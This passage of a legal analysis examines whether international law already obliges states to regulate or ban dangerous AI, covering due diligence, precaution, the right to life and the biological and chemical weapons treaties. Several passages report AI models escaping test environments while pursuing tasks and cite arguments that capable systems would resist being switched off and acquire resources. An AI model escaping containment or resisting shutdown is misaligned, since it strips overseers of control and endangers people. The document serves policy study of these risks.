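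The phrase "physical consequences" limits the Commission's articles, but not necessarily the customary rule behind them. A court could apply that rule to a purely digital disaster, though doing so would extend the law, and a government could fairly object on that ground.

### Is a contested forecast enough?

The ICJ treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science. No assessment of AI risk has the same standing in international law, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophic loss of control is.

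The duty to prevent harm does not depend on agreement about the risk. The International Law Commission asks what a "properly informed observer" would have recognised, so underestimating the risk does not excuse a developer or government. The Commission also wants states to keep looking for activities that carry such risks. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a danger. It agreed with an earlier opinion on seabed mining that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of risk, and it treated the precautionary approach as part of due diligence in this context. A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility by declining to test AI models.

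Small escapes easily meet this test. After the Hugging Face intrusion and the other incidents alleged in California's lawsuit, a well-informed government must expect more escapes, and an escaped agent may eventually reach a hospital or a power station.

Permanent loss of control over a system more capable than its makers is a different kind of forecast, because it has never happened. Leading scientists' warnings are at least plausible indications of risk, so a state may not ignore them. But the ICJ linked its most demanding standard to generally recognised evidence that significant harm is highly probable, and there is no such agreement about loss of control. Because the possible harm is so severe, a court might well require serious precautions against even a small chance of global disaster, but the climate opinion doesn't set a minimum probability or a limit on how burdensome the precautions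 could be.

Coco and Dias infer too much from the fact that AI is known to fail in situations outside its training. They argue that a state may therefore be taken to know of any harm that results when someone uses it in such situations. But knowing that software sometimes fails is different from knowing that a particular system could do significant damage abroad. If general knowledge were enough, every government would have constructive knowledge of every accident involving AI, and the foreseeability requirement would exclude almost nothing.

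### The means available to a state

The International Court of Justice expects states to use readily available technology to guard against a risk, taking into account the technology's cost and their own resources. The governments that host leading developers can afford inspectors, secure test facilities and expert staff. Nobody has a method that reliably keeps a very capable AI system under control, so these governments cannot require companies to use one. They can still require companies to test models on isolated computers and report escapes, and they can refuse permission for a test.

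The ICJ has held that other states' emissions do not remove a state's own duty to prevent harm. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) remarks that the "drop in the ocean" argument, that one state's restraint makes no real difference, has now "run dry". A government might make a similar argument about AI, that restraint at home achieves nothing if a rival builds the same system a few months later. The argument is a little stronger for AI, because a tonne of carbon that one country does not emit is a real reduction, however small, whereas a cautious country might only give the lead to a reckless one.

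But the no-harm rule concerns risk from a state's own territory, and a rival's recklessness does not make the state's own laboratories safer. The duty to cooperate is a better response to competition. The Court also recognised this duty as customary law, though again for the environment. Foster explains in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that states need not conclude a treaty but must make good-faith efforts towards collective action. If the same duty applied to AI, a government that refused even to discuss common limits would have a weak defence if it argued that others were racing.

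### What the duty would require in practice

Suppose a company plans to train a model that can find and exploit software flaws without supervision. The government of the country where the company operates decides to follow the Commission's articles.

Risk assessment comes first. The company may carry it out, but the government must appoint an authority to evaluate it and must accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. The assessment has to cover harm to people, property and the environment in other countries as well as at home. Customary law leaves the detailed content to each state, so a government could try to meet the duty with a superficial assessment.

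The company then needs a **licence** before it may begin, and a new one for any major change. Retraining the model so that it can run for weeks instead of hours would probably count as a major change. Older models that carry the same risk also need licences. If the company breaks the conditions, for example by connecting the test machines to the internet, the government must act and may withdraw the licence.

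**Notification** is harder to apply to AI. The government has to warn the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding. The drafters had in mind neighbouring states, such as two that share a river, but a model that spreads through the internet could affect nearly every country. Six months is also a long time in an industry that replaces its best models several times a year. A full description of the model's abilities might also help criminals. The articles let a state withhold information vital to national security or industrial secrets, and AI developers and their governments would surely use this exception often.

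**Consultation** lets the other states propose safeguards, such as a shared emergency contact or a delay until hospitals have repaired a known flaw. Both sides must negotiate in good faith. If they cannot agree, the government may still authorise the project, but it must take the other states' interests into account.

These steps differ in legal force. The ICJ has recognised assessment, notification and consultation as part of the customary duty, at least for the environment. Custom also requires a national system of regulation and enforcement, but the licence requirement and the six-month wait come from the Commission's articles.

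### When the duty could amount to a ban

A state must choose measures that are adequate to the risk. Suppose an assessment finds a 1 in 100 chance that an AI model will escape during testing and cause deaths abroad. If isolating the computers cuts that chance to 1 in 100,000, the state can license the test on condition that they are isolated. If isolation makes little difference and nobody has another safeguard, refusing the licence may be the only adequate measure. The law sets no numerical threshold, but in such a case the duty of care has the same effect as a prohibition.

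This is the best argument that existing law can already forbid some uncontrollable AI, but it falls far short of establishing a red line. The prohibition would apply only to a particular project in one state, and it would end once someone invented a good enough safeguard. Two governments could also assess the same model in good faith and reach different answers. The International Law Commission states that a failure to take preventive measures does not imply that the activity itself is prohibited. Under its articles, states are to prevent significant harm "or at any event to minimize the risk thereof", which implies that some dangerous activities will continue.

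The duty did not lead to a ban in any of these cases. The smelter at Trail kept operating under emission controls, and the mill in Uruguay stayed open. In the climate opinion, the court did not prohibit fossil fuel production, even with undisputed science and a stringent standard, but it said that failing to take appropriate action, including over production, licences and subsidies, may be unlawful. A court is unlikely to be stricter with AI, where the evidence is more contested. Coco and Dias also stop well short of a general ban. They suggest that states consider a moratorium on fully automated weapons and military systems, especially the unpredictable kind that the ICRC wants to prohibit.

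### Who could bring a claim

A state that suffers damage can demand that the responsible state stop the breach and pay compensation. Until recently, it was unclear whether anyone could complain before damage occurred. Coco and Dias wrote in 2021 that a state breaches the no-harm rule only after harm has happened and the state has failed to compensate the victim. Under the climate opinion, however, a state that fails to take appropriate measures may break the law "whether that act causes harm or not", and only a claim for compensation requires proof of damage, as Völkerrechtsblog explains.

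The ICJ also held that each state owes all others a duty to protect the climate system, so even a state that has not been injured may invoke it. If judges accepted the same for AI, Fiji could object to an unsafe laboratory in California or Shenzhen before anything had gone wrong. The judges would first have to decide that the court's reasoning about the climate, which every state shares, also applies to AI.

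An early claim matters because compensation is a poor remedy for loss of control. The International Law Commission preferred prevention because money often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed. It later drafted principles on compensation, intended as a residual scheme for cases that no special rules cover. Compensation worked tolerably well for damaged crops in Washington, but it cannot bring back the dead, and in the worst disasters that scientists describe, there might be no functioning government to pay or receive it. An order to stop the breach might be just as useless, since a state cannot switch off a system that it no longer controls. Even after a smaller accident, the claimant would have to prove which model did the damage, perhaps from records that only the developer holds.

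Finding a court would be harder still. The ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Canada agreed to the Trail arbitration, Albania accepted the Court's jurisdiction by letter, and Uruguay had signed a river treaty that sent disputes to the Court. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. The ICJ has held that a state must consent to be sued however important the duty at issue, so the right to complain on behalf of all states does not remove this obstacle. The Commission's articles would let either side insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, but only if states turned them into a treaty.

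The General Assembly could instead ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on what states owe one another over dangerous AI. The request would not need American or Chinese consent, and no state has a veto in the Assembly. Small island states led the campaign for the climate opinion, which was also requested through the Assembly. The judges could clarify whether due diligence extends to digital harm and how much evidence a state may demand before it must act. The opinion would not be binding, and it could be slow to arrive, since the climate opinion took more than two years from request to delivery.

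## Precaution and the right to life

A government that doubts the forecasts of disaster can always say that it is waiting for better evidence. Lawyers developed the precautionary principle to take that excuse away. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, combine it with the right to life. The result is the fullest argument so far that international law already obliges states to act on the risk of human extinction from AI. It has five steps:

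1. Precaution is a general principle of international law.
2. It covers dangerous technology as well as the environment.
3. AI threatens serious or irreversible damage, which is enough to trigger the principle.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, and precaution is part of that obligation.
5. States must therefore regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about whether it could wipe out humanity.

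The conclusion is a duty to act, not an existing ban. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work.

### Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not treat a "lack of full scientific certainty" as an excuse to put off cost-effective measures against environmental damage. The declaration is not a treaty, although several treaties contain similar wording. During the climate talks of 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small islands could not wait for conclusive proof.

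Read literally, Principle 15 is narrower than people often suppose, because it rules out only scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Suppose a minister refuses to require licences for AI laboratories because the science is unsettled, licences would be expensive and a rival country would not follow. Under Principle 15, the minister could no longer rely on the unsettled science but could still point to the rival, and could still argue about the expense because the principle covers only cost-effective measures.

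### Three versions of precaution

Lawyers have derived three quite different rules from this wording.

| Version | Rule | Leading example | Effect on an AI model of disputed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action required | A state must act on a plausible threat | Seabed mining opinion, 2011 | The government breaks the law if it ignores the warnings |
| Action permitted | A state may act without waiting for proof | WTO ruling on asbestos, 2001 | The government may restrict the model or leave it alone |
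| Burden of proof reversed | An activity must wait until its proponent shows that it is safe | World Charter for Nature, 1982 | The developer may not release the model until it has proved the model safe |

Druzin and colleagues need the version of the precautionary principle that requires action. Their best authority is a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea required states that sponsor mining companies to act on "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Court of Human Rights also relied on the principle in 2009, when it held that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to seriously assess an industrial hazard and inform the public.

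The permissive version is useful mainly as a defence. If Canada banned imports of machines that ran a particular AI model, the exporting country might complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In the asbestos case, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may base health policy in good faith on a "divergent" scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources, so Canada would not have to show that most AI researchers agreed with it. This would help a state defend its own red line but would not press other states to adopt one.

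Reversing the burden of proof would come closest to a red line. Druzin and colleagues concede that this version lacks sufficient international support, but they think it is logical for AI because the developer holds most of the information about the danger. Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the ICJ reasoned similarly about French nuclear tests in a 1995 dissent. A 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic also set a treaty precedent by requiring states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report studies showing that it would not harm people or marine life.

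However, states wrote that burden into a treaty, and for only one activity. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ accepted that precaution might help to interpret the river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but it refused to treat it as "a reversal of the burden of proof". The Court would not reverse the burden for a paper mill on a shared river, so a claimant can hardly assume that it would for software. A strict burden of proof would also ban most of the leading models, since nobody can yet prove that a very capable model will stay under control. States might want that result, but they have not accepted it by signing declarations about the environment.

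### Beyond the environment

Druzin and colleagues can cite plenty of support for the claim that precaution is general law. Treaties on the ozone layer, the climate, fish stocks and biodiversity all include it, and the law of the sea tribunal saw "a trend" towards making it part of customary law. But in its 2006 ruling in *Biotech*, a complaint about Europe's slow approval of genetically modified crops, a WTO panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law.

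That observation is now twenty years old, and later legal opinions have undermined it. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, and in its 2025 climate opinion the ICJ treated precaution as part of due diligence. The claim that precaution binds states generally is now defensible for environmental harm.

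The newer opinions all concern the environment, so they do not extend the precautionary principle to AI. The contrary authorities are much harder to answer for AI. In the *Hormones* case of 1998, the European Communities relied on precaution to defend their ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The WTO's Appellate Body replied that the principle, "at least outside the field of international environmental law", still lacked an authoritative formulation. It added that precaution could not override the ordinary interpretation of the WTO's agreement on food safety.

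The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that precaution in general international law is "restricted to the environment". Hostility to the principle doesn't explain this conclusion, since he holds that within environmental law states must take effective action wherever there are reasonable grounds for concern.

Druzin and colleagues cite *Biotech*, *Hormones* and Trouwborst in their footnotes but do not really answer them. They rely on a leading textbook's view that precaution has a role outside the environmental field, and on treaties about chemicals, biotechnology and food. Toxic chemicals and modified crops reach people through soil, water and food, so those treaties deal with harms closely related to environmental harm. The food safety agreement permits, but does not require, a government to adopt provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient. The EU's General Court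 did extend precaution to health and consumer safety, but as a principle of EU law.

Their other argument is historical. The Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns, and the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 warned that people could do "incalculable harm" by misusing their power to transform their surroundings. Druzin and colleagues infer that precaution was always about protecting people and therefore suits AI. But a rule's purpose does not fix its scope. Food hygiene laws also protect human life, for example, but they don't apply to bridges. Precaution may well suit AI, and extending the law to cover it would be reasonable, but a government could also reasonably deny that the law has already been extended.

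### Whether AI meets the threshold

Extinction is irreversible damage, so the difficulty is showing that a threat of it exists. Druzin and colleagues place AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute. They argue that alarm among so many experts is enough to show a threat, and cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of language processing researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century.

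A survey shows that experts are worried, but a court would want to know why. Although Principle 15 does not require full certainty, it implies that there must be some evidence. Druzin and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argue that a highly capable system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both would help it reach that goal.

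When they wrote, most of the support for this was theoretical. The Next Web remarked in September 2026 that the case for red lines once rested on extrapolation and now rests partly on incident reports. The escape of OpenAI's models in July is evidence that a system can get out of a test environment while pursuing a task, but not that such a system could kill everyone. Still, "plausible indications" is a low threshold, and AI probably meets it.

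### The cost objections

The American law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain while experts disagree about the danger, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned in 2019 that precautionary rules, driven by exaggerated fears, would slow innovation and economic growth.

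Druzin and colleagues reply that cost-effectiveness is a different test from cost-benefit analysis. If two security measures would prevent an escape equally well, a government that follows Principle 15 should require the $1 million measure instead of the $10 million one. It does not first have to prove that preventing the escape is worth $1 million.

They also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work critics often use to support their case. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein attacked strong versions of precaution as "paralyzing" because regulation and inaction both carry risks, a criticism McGinnis relies on. But in the same book he accepted an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. For those, he wrote, a large margin of safety makes sense, though regulators should still choose the cheapest effective measures.

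This is a good answer to McGinnis, but Sunstein's principle is advice to regulators and has no legal force. It also gives little guidance when restricting AI and not restricting it may both lead to catastrophe. AI might help to stop a pandemic, and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics encourages states to use it against disease outbreaks, partly to protect the right to life. A long moratorium could therefore lead to deaths too. Isolating the computers used for dangerous tests would delay a developer somewhat but would not mean giving up a vaccine, so precaution is a much stronger argument for that kind of safeguard than for a general halt.

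McGinnis's advice to wait works for hazards that people can study by trial and error. Druzin and colleagues answer that humanity may have only one chance to control a superhuman system. Waiting also has to end at some point, and regulators know a good deal more now than they did in 2022, when McGinnis published this advice.

### Article 6 and General Comment 36

No court is dedicated to enforcing precaution, which is one reason Druzin and colleagues turn to human rights. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, recognizes every human being's right to life, requires the law to protect it, and prohibits "arbitrarily" depriving anyone of life. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

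Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law and so binds every state. That is surely true of the ban on arbitrary killing, but it is much less clear that custom includes every protective duty lawyers have since found in Article 6, and the argument depends on those duties. The ban on arbitrary killing applies to states and their agents, so it would cover an army's AI programme but not a private laboratory. Companies should respect human rights under the UN's principles on business and human rights, but those principles are not legally binding.

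The protective duties extend to private laboratories because they require the state to control what companies do. The main guide to these duties is *General comment No. 36* (2018) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the eighteen independent experts who monitor compliance with the Covenant. The Committee's general comments do not bind states, but the ICJ said in 2010 that it gives the Committee's interpretations "great weight".

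The UN Human Rights Committee says states must adopt laws or other measures to protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private companies. It says they should also prepare for disasters such as "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". An escaped model that shut down a country's hospitals would create the same kind of emergency. A state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies.

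The Committee limits the duty to reasonable measures that do not impose "disproportionate burdens" on the state. A government that avoided McGinnis's objection under Principle 15 could therefore raise a version of it under Article 6, by claiming that a particular safeguard was too burdensome for the risk.

Druzin and colleagues attach great importance to the UN Human Rights Committee's endorsement of precaution, but its wording is mild. In a paragraph on the environment, the Committee wrote that states should "pay due regard to the precautionary approach". To extend this to AI, Druzin and colleagues invoke the rule that courts should interpret rights so that they are effective in practice. Yuval Shany, the lead author of the Committee's comment, compared intervening at the last minute to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. The rule of effectiveness is well established, but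 it cannot justify the extension to AI by itself, since the same reasoning would turn almost any serious danger into a human rights matter.

### Weapons in General Comment 36

The UN Human Rights Committee was bolder about autonomous weapons. In its view, states should not develop and operate them, in war or peace, without first establishing that their use would respect the right to life and comply with the rest of international law. In effect, this reverses the burden of proof, which the ICJ declined to do in *Pulp Mills*. The Committee's standard also covers development, which the rules on attacks do not.

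In an armed conflict, the right to life adds less than this suggests, because the Committee accepts that killing in accordance with humanitarian law is generally not arbitrary. But a police officer may use potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. A police drone that fired on anyone who matched a profile would fail that test, however accurate its sensors were. Article 6 therefore gives campaigners a stronger legal basis than the Geneva Conventions for a red line that applies outside war.

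The UN Human Rights Committee wrote that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction is incompatible with respect for the right to life. States with nuclear deterrents evidently do not accept this. The Committee also wrote that states "must take all necessary measures" to stop proliferation, including to terrorists and other non-state actors, which is more useful for a red line on uplift. A government that allowed the release of a model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen would struggle to show that it had taken all necessary measures. But the Committee tied these duties to states' other international obligations, so how much the duties require depends largely on the weapons treaties.

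The Committee wrote nothing comparable about AI that escapes human control. A lawyer arguing for that red line can rely only on the general duty to protect life, which has two weaknesses.

### People outside the state's territory

If a model escaped from a laboratory in California and killed patients in Lyon, the United States would not obviously have violated their right to life. Under the Covenant, a state owes rights to people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The United States has long interpreted this to require both conditions, which the patients in Lyon would not meet.

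The UN Human Rights Committee takes a broader view, writing that states must regulate companies based in their territory whose activities have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state may be responsible for significant cross-border environmental damage that originates in its territory. They conclude that this "clearly" applies to any threat to life, including AI.

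It is not so clear whether a state must protect people in other countries from risks that arise on its territory. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by six young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over greenhouse gas emissions. It held that the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction, even though the emissions affected them. A French patient would face the same obstacle in suing Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

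The limit on jurisdiction matters less for the risk that Druzin and colleagues have in mind, an AI system that threatens all of humanity. Such a system would also threaten people in the country that built it, and no government disputes that it must protect people on its own soil. American residents could argue that Article 6 protects them from a laboratory in California without having to argue that it also covers people abroad. The limit is therefore most damaging for smaller accidents whose victims are all abroad, and the no-harm rule is the better basis for those cases.

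### Threats that are not imminent

In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher had become obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. The European Court of Human Rights held that the police would have breached their duty to protect life only if they had known, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to identified people. This test is demanding, and nobody could show such a risk from an AI system that does not exist yet.

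Druzin and colleagues reply that courts have relaxed the test for dangers to the public at large. The European Court requires states to regulate "the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of hazardous activities, but leaves them some choice of means. It applied this approach to a rubbish tip near people's homes in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). The standard would suit AI laboratories well, and it is the most concrete description yet of what a duty to regulate them would require.

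But experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years before the rubbish tip exploded and killed 39 people, and the case reached the court only after those deaths. The judgment shows that a state can have a duty to act without knowing who will die, but it does not show that a state must act when experts disagree about whether the hazard is real.

The most relevant case is *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which people from the low-lying Torres Strait Islands complained to the Human Rights Committee about climate change. Druzin and colleagues cite it because the Committee considered threats to life that lay ten to fifteen years ahead. They do not mention that the islanders lost on Article 6, which protects the right to life. The Committee found violations of other rights, but not of Article 6, because it reasoned that the time remaining would allow Australia to take measures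 to protect the islanders and, if necessary, move them.

A government could use the same reasoning to defend inaction on AI, arguing that if a dangerous system is ten years away, there is still time to regulate it. The best reply is that the sea threatening the islanders would rise visibly, a few millimetres at a time, while a loss of control over AI might come suddenly and leave no time for protective measures. A court that accepted this would have good reason to require action earlier than the Committee required of Australia, but no court or committee has yet done so.

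Even a successful claim would probably lead to an order to regulate AI rather than prohibit it. Druzin and colleagues come closest to calling for a prohibition when they write that states must reconsider whether their AI programmes are compatible with the right to life if nobody can design AI to respect it.

### Türk's call for red lines

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, linked human rights to AI red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. According to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence and called for "cast iron guarantees" of its safety "before it is too late". He also demanded independent verification and promised to write to AI companies, urging them to reduce the risks within their control.

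The speech has political weight but creates no law, because a High Commissioner cannot legislate. As The Next Web noted, the Council cannot bind states either. The speech is also not good evidence of customary law, which depends on what states do and believe. Türk asked the countries that host AI to "come together around agreed red lines", according to Citizen Digital's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). They have not yet done so.

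His office had published a more legal document in June, a study of states' human rights obligations throughout the life of an AI system. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) describes human rights due diligence as the study's foundation. Due diligence fits a duty to act much better than it fits a ban.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

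The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI and human rights, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

"Shall" makes the assessment compulsory, but each government decides for itself whether a use is incompatible and what to do about it. The clause places a duty only on governments, so it does not go as far as requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe, which Druzin and colleagues cite it to support. It also refers to "uses", while loss of control concerns how a system behaves. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says only that parties "are encouraged" to ensure that systems have effective mechanisms for human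 oversight.

The convention also leaves out much of what the red lines are meant to cover. It does not cover national defence, or research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing those systems could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An escape like the one in July might fall within that exception. A party may apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies not acting for a public authority, or take other suitable measures. Norway has chosen to apply them, while the EU will do so through its AI Act.

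Article 16(4) is not yet binding. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to the European law journal eucrim. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China. Only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, had ratified the convention. Once it is in force, a government can comply with Article 16(4) by considering a ban on uncontrollable AI in good faith, even if it decides against one.

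## What the biological and chemical weapons treaties already forbid

The no-harm rule and the right to life oblige governments to take care, but a careful government may still license a dangerous project. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) ban the weapons they cover outright. Both apply in peacetime and forbid development as well as possession, and the United States, China and Russia have joined both. Campaigners for a red line on uplift therefore have much stronger existing law to build on than campaigners for one on loss of control. However, states wrote these treaties to abolish their own arsenals, and most of the AI systems in question belong to companies that do not want to make weapons.

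### The operative articles

| Article | Content | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| BWC I | Never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons | Ban |
| BWC III | Never transfer them to anyone, or help another state to make or acquire them | Ban |
| BWC IV | Take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent the same conduct at home | Duty to act |
| CWC I(1)(a) to (c) | Never develop, make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or make military preparations to use them | Ban |
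| CWC I(1)(d) | Never assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the convention forbids | Ban |
| CWC II | Defines a chemical weapon | Definition |
| CWC VI | Ensure that people make and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes | Duty to act |
| CWC VII | Impose the same prohibitions on people and companies, with criminal penalties | Duty to act |

The CWC's ban on assistance covers more recipients than the BWC's. Under the CWC, a state may not help "anyone", and the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that this includes companies and individuals. BWC Article III forbids transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations. A government that coached a terrorist group without handing over any material could argue that it had complied with the article's wording.

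The BWC's members narrowed this gap at a 2011 Review Conference, where they agreed that Article III covers any recipient at the "international, national or sub-national levels". Lawyers use such agreements to interpret a treaty, although "recipient" may refer only to the article's ban on transfers and not to its ban on assistance. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, goes further in *Biological Weapons Convention*, which summarises the article as forbidding assistance to "anyone", but a summary cannot change the text. The members could have clarified the point in 2022, but they dropped their usual article-by-article review because they could not agree on its contents, according to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023).

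These articles bind companies only through national law, which many states were slow to pass. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the CWC. According to the OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), only 40 of the convention's 119 members had reported their laws eighteen months after it took effect, and only 26 of the texts the OPCW reviewed looked comprehensive enough to work. Most members have since passed laws, but a company's obligations still depend on the country it operates in.

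### The general purpose criterion

Both treaties define what they cover by purpose rather than by a closed list of substances, an approach known as the general purpose criterion. BWC Article I covers any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". CWC Article II covers every toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

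A water company may lawfully hold tonnes of chlorine. In the Syrian civil war, the same chemical became a chemical weapon when someone loaded it into bombs, even though it is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of closely monitored chemicals.

*Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the criterion has a subjective part, intent, and an objective part, the types and quantities of chemicals. An inspector can check the objective part. If a laboratory says it needs a few grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks but has 50 kilograms, the inspector can see that the quantity doesn't fit the stated purpose without having to establish what the director intended.

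The drafters chose this method so that the treaties would not go out of date. According to the U.S. government's analysis, the CWC definition covers "all known and unknown, and future toxic chemicals" that nobody can justify for permitted purposes. In 2011 the BWC's members reaffirmed that Article I applies to developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields of science. Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at Cambridge, concludes that the use of AI makes no difference under either convention. A pathogen designed by an AI model is as illegal as any other if the person who holds it has no peaceful purpose.

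The treaties may cover a weapon made with the help of an AI model without covering the model itself. Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* that the BWC can already deal with AI-designed pathogens and with language models that make weapons easier to build, because the result is still a biological agent. Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) see a gap in *Redefining Biological Weapons* and would add "digital systems, computer code" to the definition. Their main worry is an attacker who hacks a DNA synthesis machine to produce something harmful, but the BWC seems to cover that case already, since Article I applies to agents whatever their origin or method of production. They are right, though, that the definition does not mention software.

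The CWC comes slightly closer to covering software, because its definition includes equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" chemical munitions. The United States reads "directly" as "solely", so it does not count artillery and aircraft that can deliver gas as chemical weapons. A program whose only function was to control gas shells might count, if software is equipment, but a general AI model has other uses, as aircraft do, and probably would not.

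### Five cases

The treaties apply very differently depending on who builds the model and who misuses it:

| Case | Who is bound | Main articles | What must be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state trains a model for its own weapons programme | The state | BWC I; CWC I(1)(a) and (c) | The training was part of developing a banned weapon or preparing to use one |
| A state supplies such a model to another state | The supplier, and the recipient if it has joined the treaty | BWC III; CWC I(1)(d) | The supplier knew what the model was for |
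| A company sells a general model and a user turns it to weapons work | User and company, through national law; their government | BWC IV; CWC VI and VII | The user's hostile purpose; usually, the company's knowledge of it; for the government, inadequate measures |
| A developer publishes the weights of a capable biological design model | The developer, through national law; its government | BWC IV | A national law forbade publication, or the government neglected a necessary measure |
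| A private person uses a chatbot to plan an attack | The person, through national law; the government, which must have such a law | BWC IV; CWC VII | Intent, and an act that national law punishes |

**A state's own programme** is the clearest breach and perhaps the hardest to prove. A defence ministry could say that it trained the model to design vaccines, and many of the same files would also serve for designing weapons. Bijl and colleagues call the difficulty of proving intent the treaty's critical weakness, and the BWC has no inspectors to look for evidence. There is also some doubt about when development begins, because Article I doesn't mention research. A ministry that had only asked its model for designs might say that it was still doing research.

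The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids "military preparations" to use chemical weapons, which the U.S. government takes to include planning, organisation and training. An army that trained an AI model to plan gas attacks could therefore break the convention before making any gas.

**Supplying another state** with the model would probably not count as a transfer under BWC Article III, because the banned transfers are of agents, weapons and equipment. The supplier would instead break the ban on assistance, which is stricter than the general law on complicity between states. The general rule, Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, makes a state responsible for helping another state break international law if it does so with "knowledge of the circumstances". The ICJ has recognised this rule as custom, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security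 (2023).

Under Article 16, a supplier is responsible only if the recipient has acted unlawfully. North Korea has not joined the CWC, so it might argue that no treaty forbids it to possess nerve gas. CWC Article I(1)(d) avoids this argument by forbidding help with anything "prohibited to a State Party", whoever does it. The supplier may be in breach even if the recipient never builds the weapon. The ICRC takes this view of the almost identical clause in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons and describes that clause as a stand-alone obligation.

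A company whose customer uses its language model to make a poison for an attack has usually committed no offence. The customer is guilty under any law that follows the OPCW's model legislation, which also forbids assisting anyone, in any way, to do what the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits. But criminal laws normally require a guilty state of mind. The American chemical weapons statute, for example, punishes a person who "knowingly" assists. A company that knew nothing about the customer would not be liable under that statute, but one whose staff had read the conversations and kept the account open might be.

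The company's government has duties of its own. CWC Article VI is of limited use here because it obliges the government to monitor firms that handle chemicals, which would cover the seller of the ingredients but not the seller of the software. BWC Article IV is more promising because it requires a state to "prevent" the development of biological weapons as well as prohibit it. In 2011 the treaty's members called for laws that keep unauthorised people away from dangerous agents in laboratories. If AI made those precautions inadequate, a lawyer could fairly argue that further measures had become necessary. The government would still choose the measures, and it might screen orders for synthetic DNA instead of regulating AI models.

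**Publishing weights** lets people download a model without anyone asking what they intend to do with it, whereas the 2011 conference asked states to authorise relevant transfers only when the intended use is permitted. The same conference warned states not to use Article III to restrict exchanges for peaceful purposes, and BWC Article X gives members a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of scientific information. A developer who publishes a model for vaccine research can cite that right.

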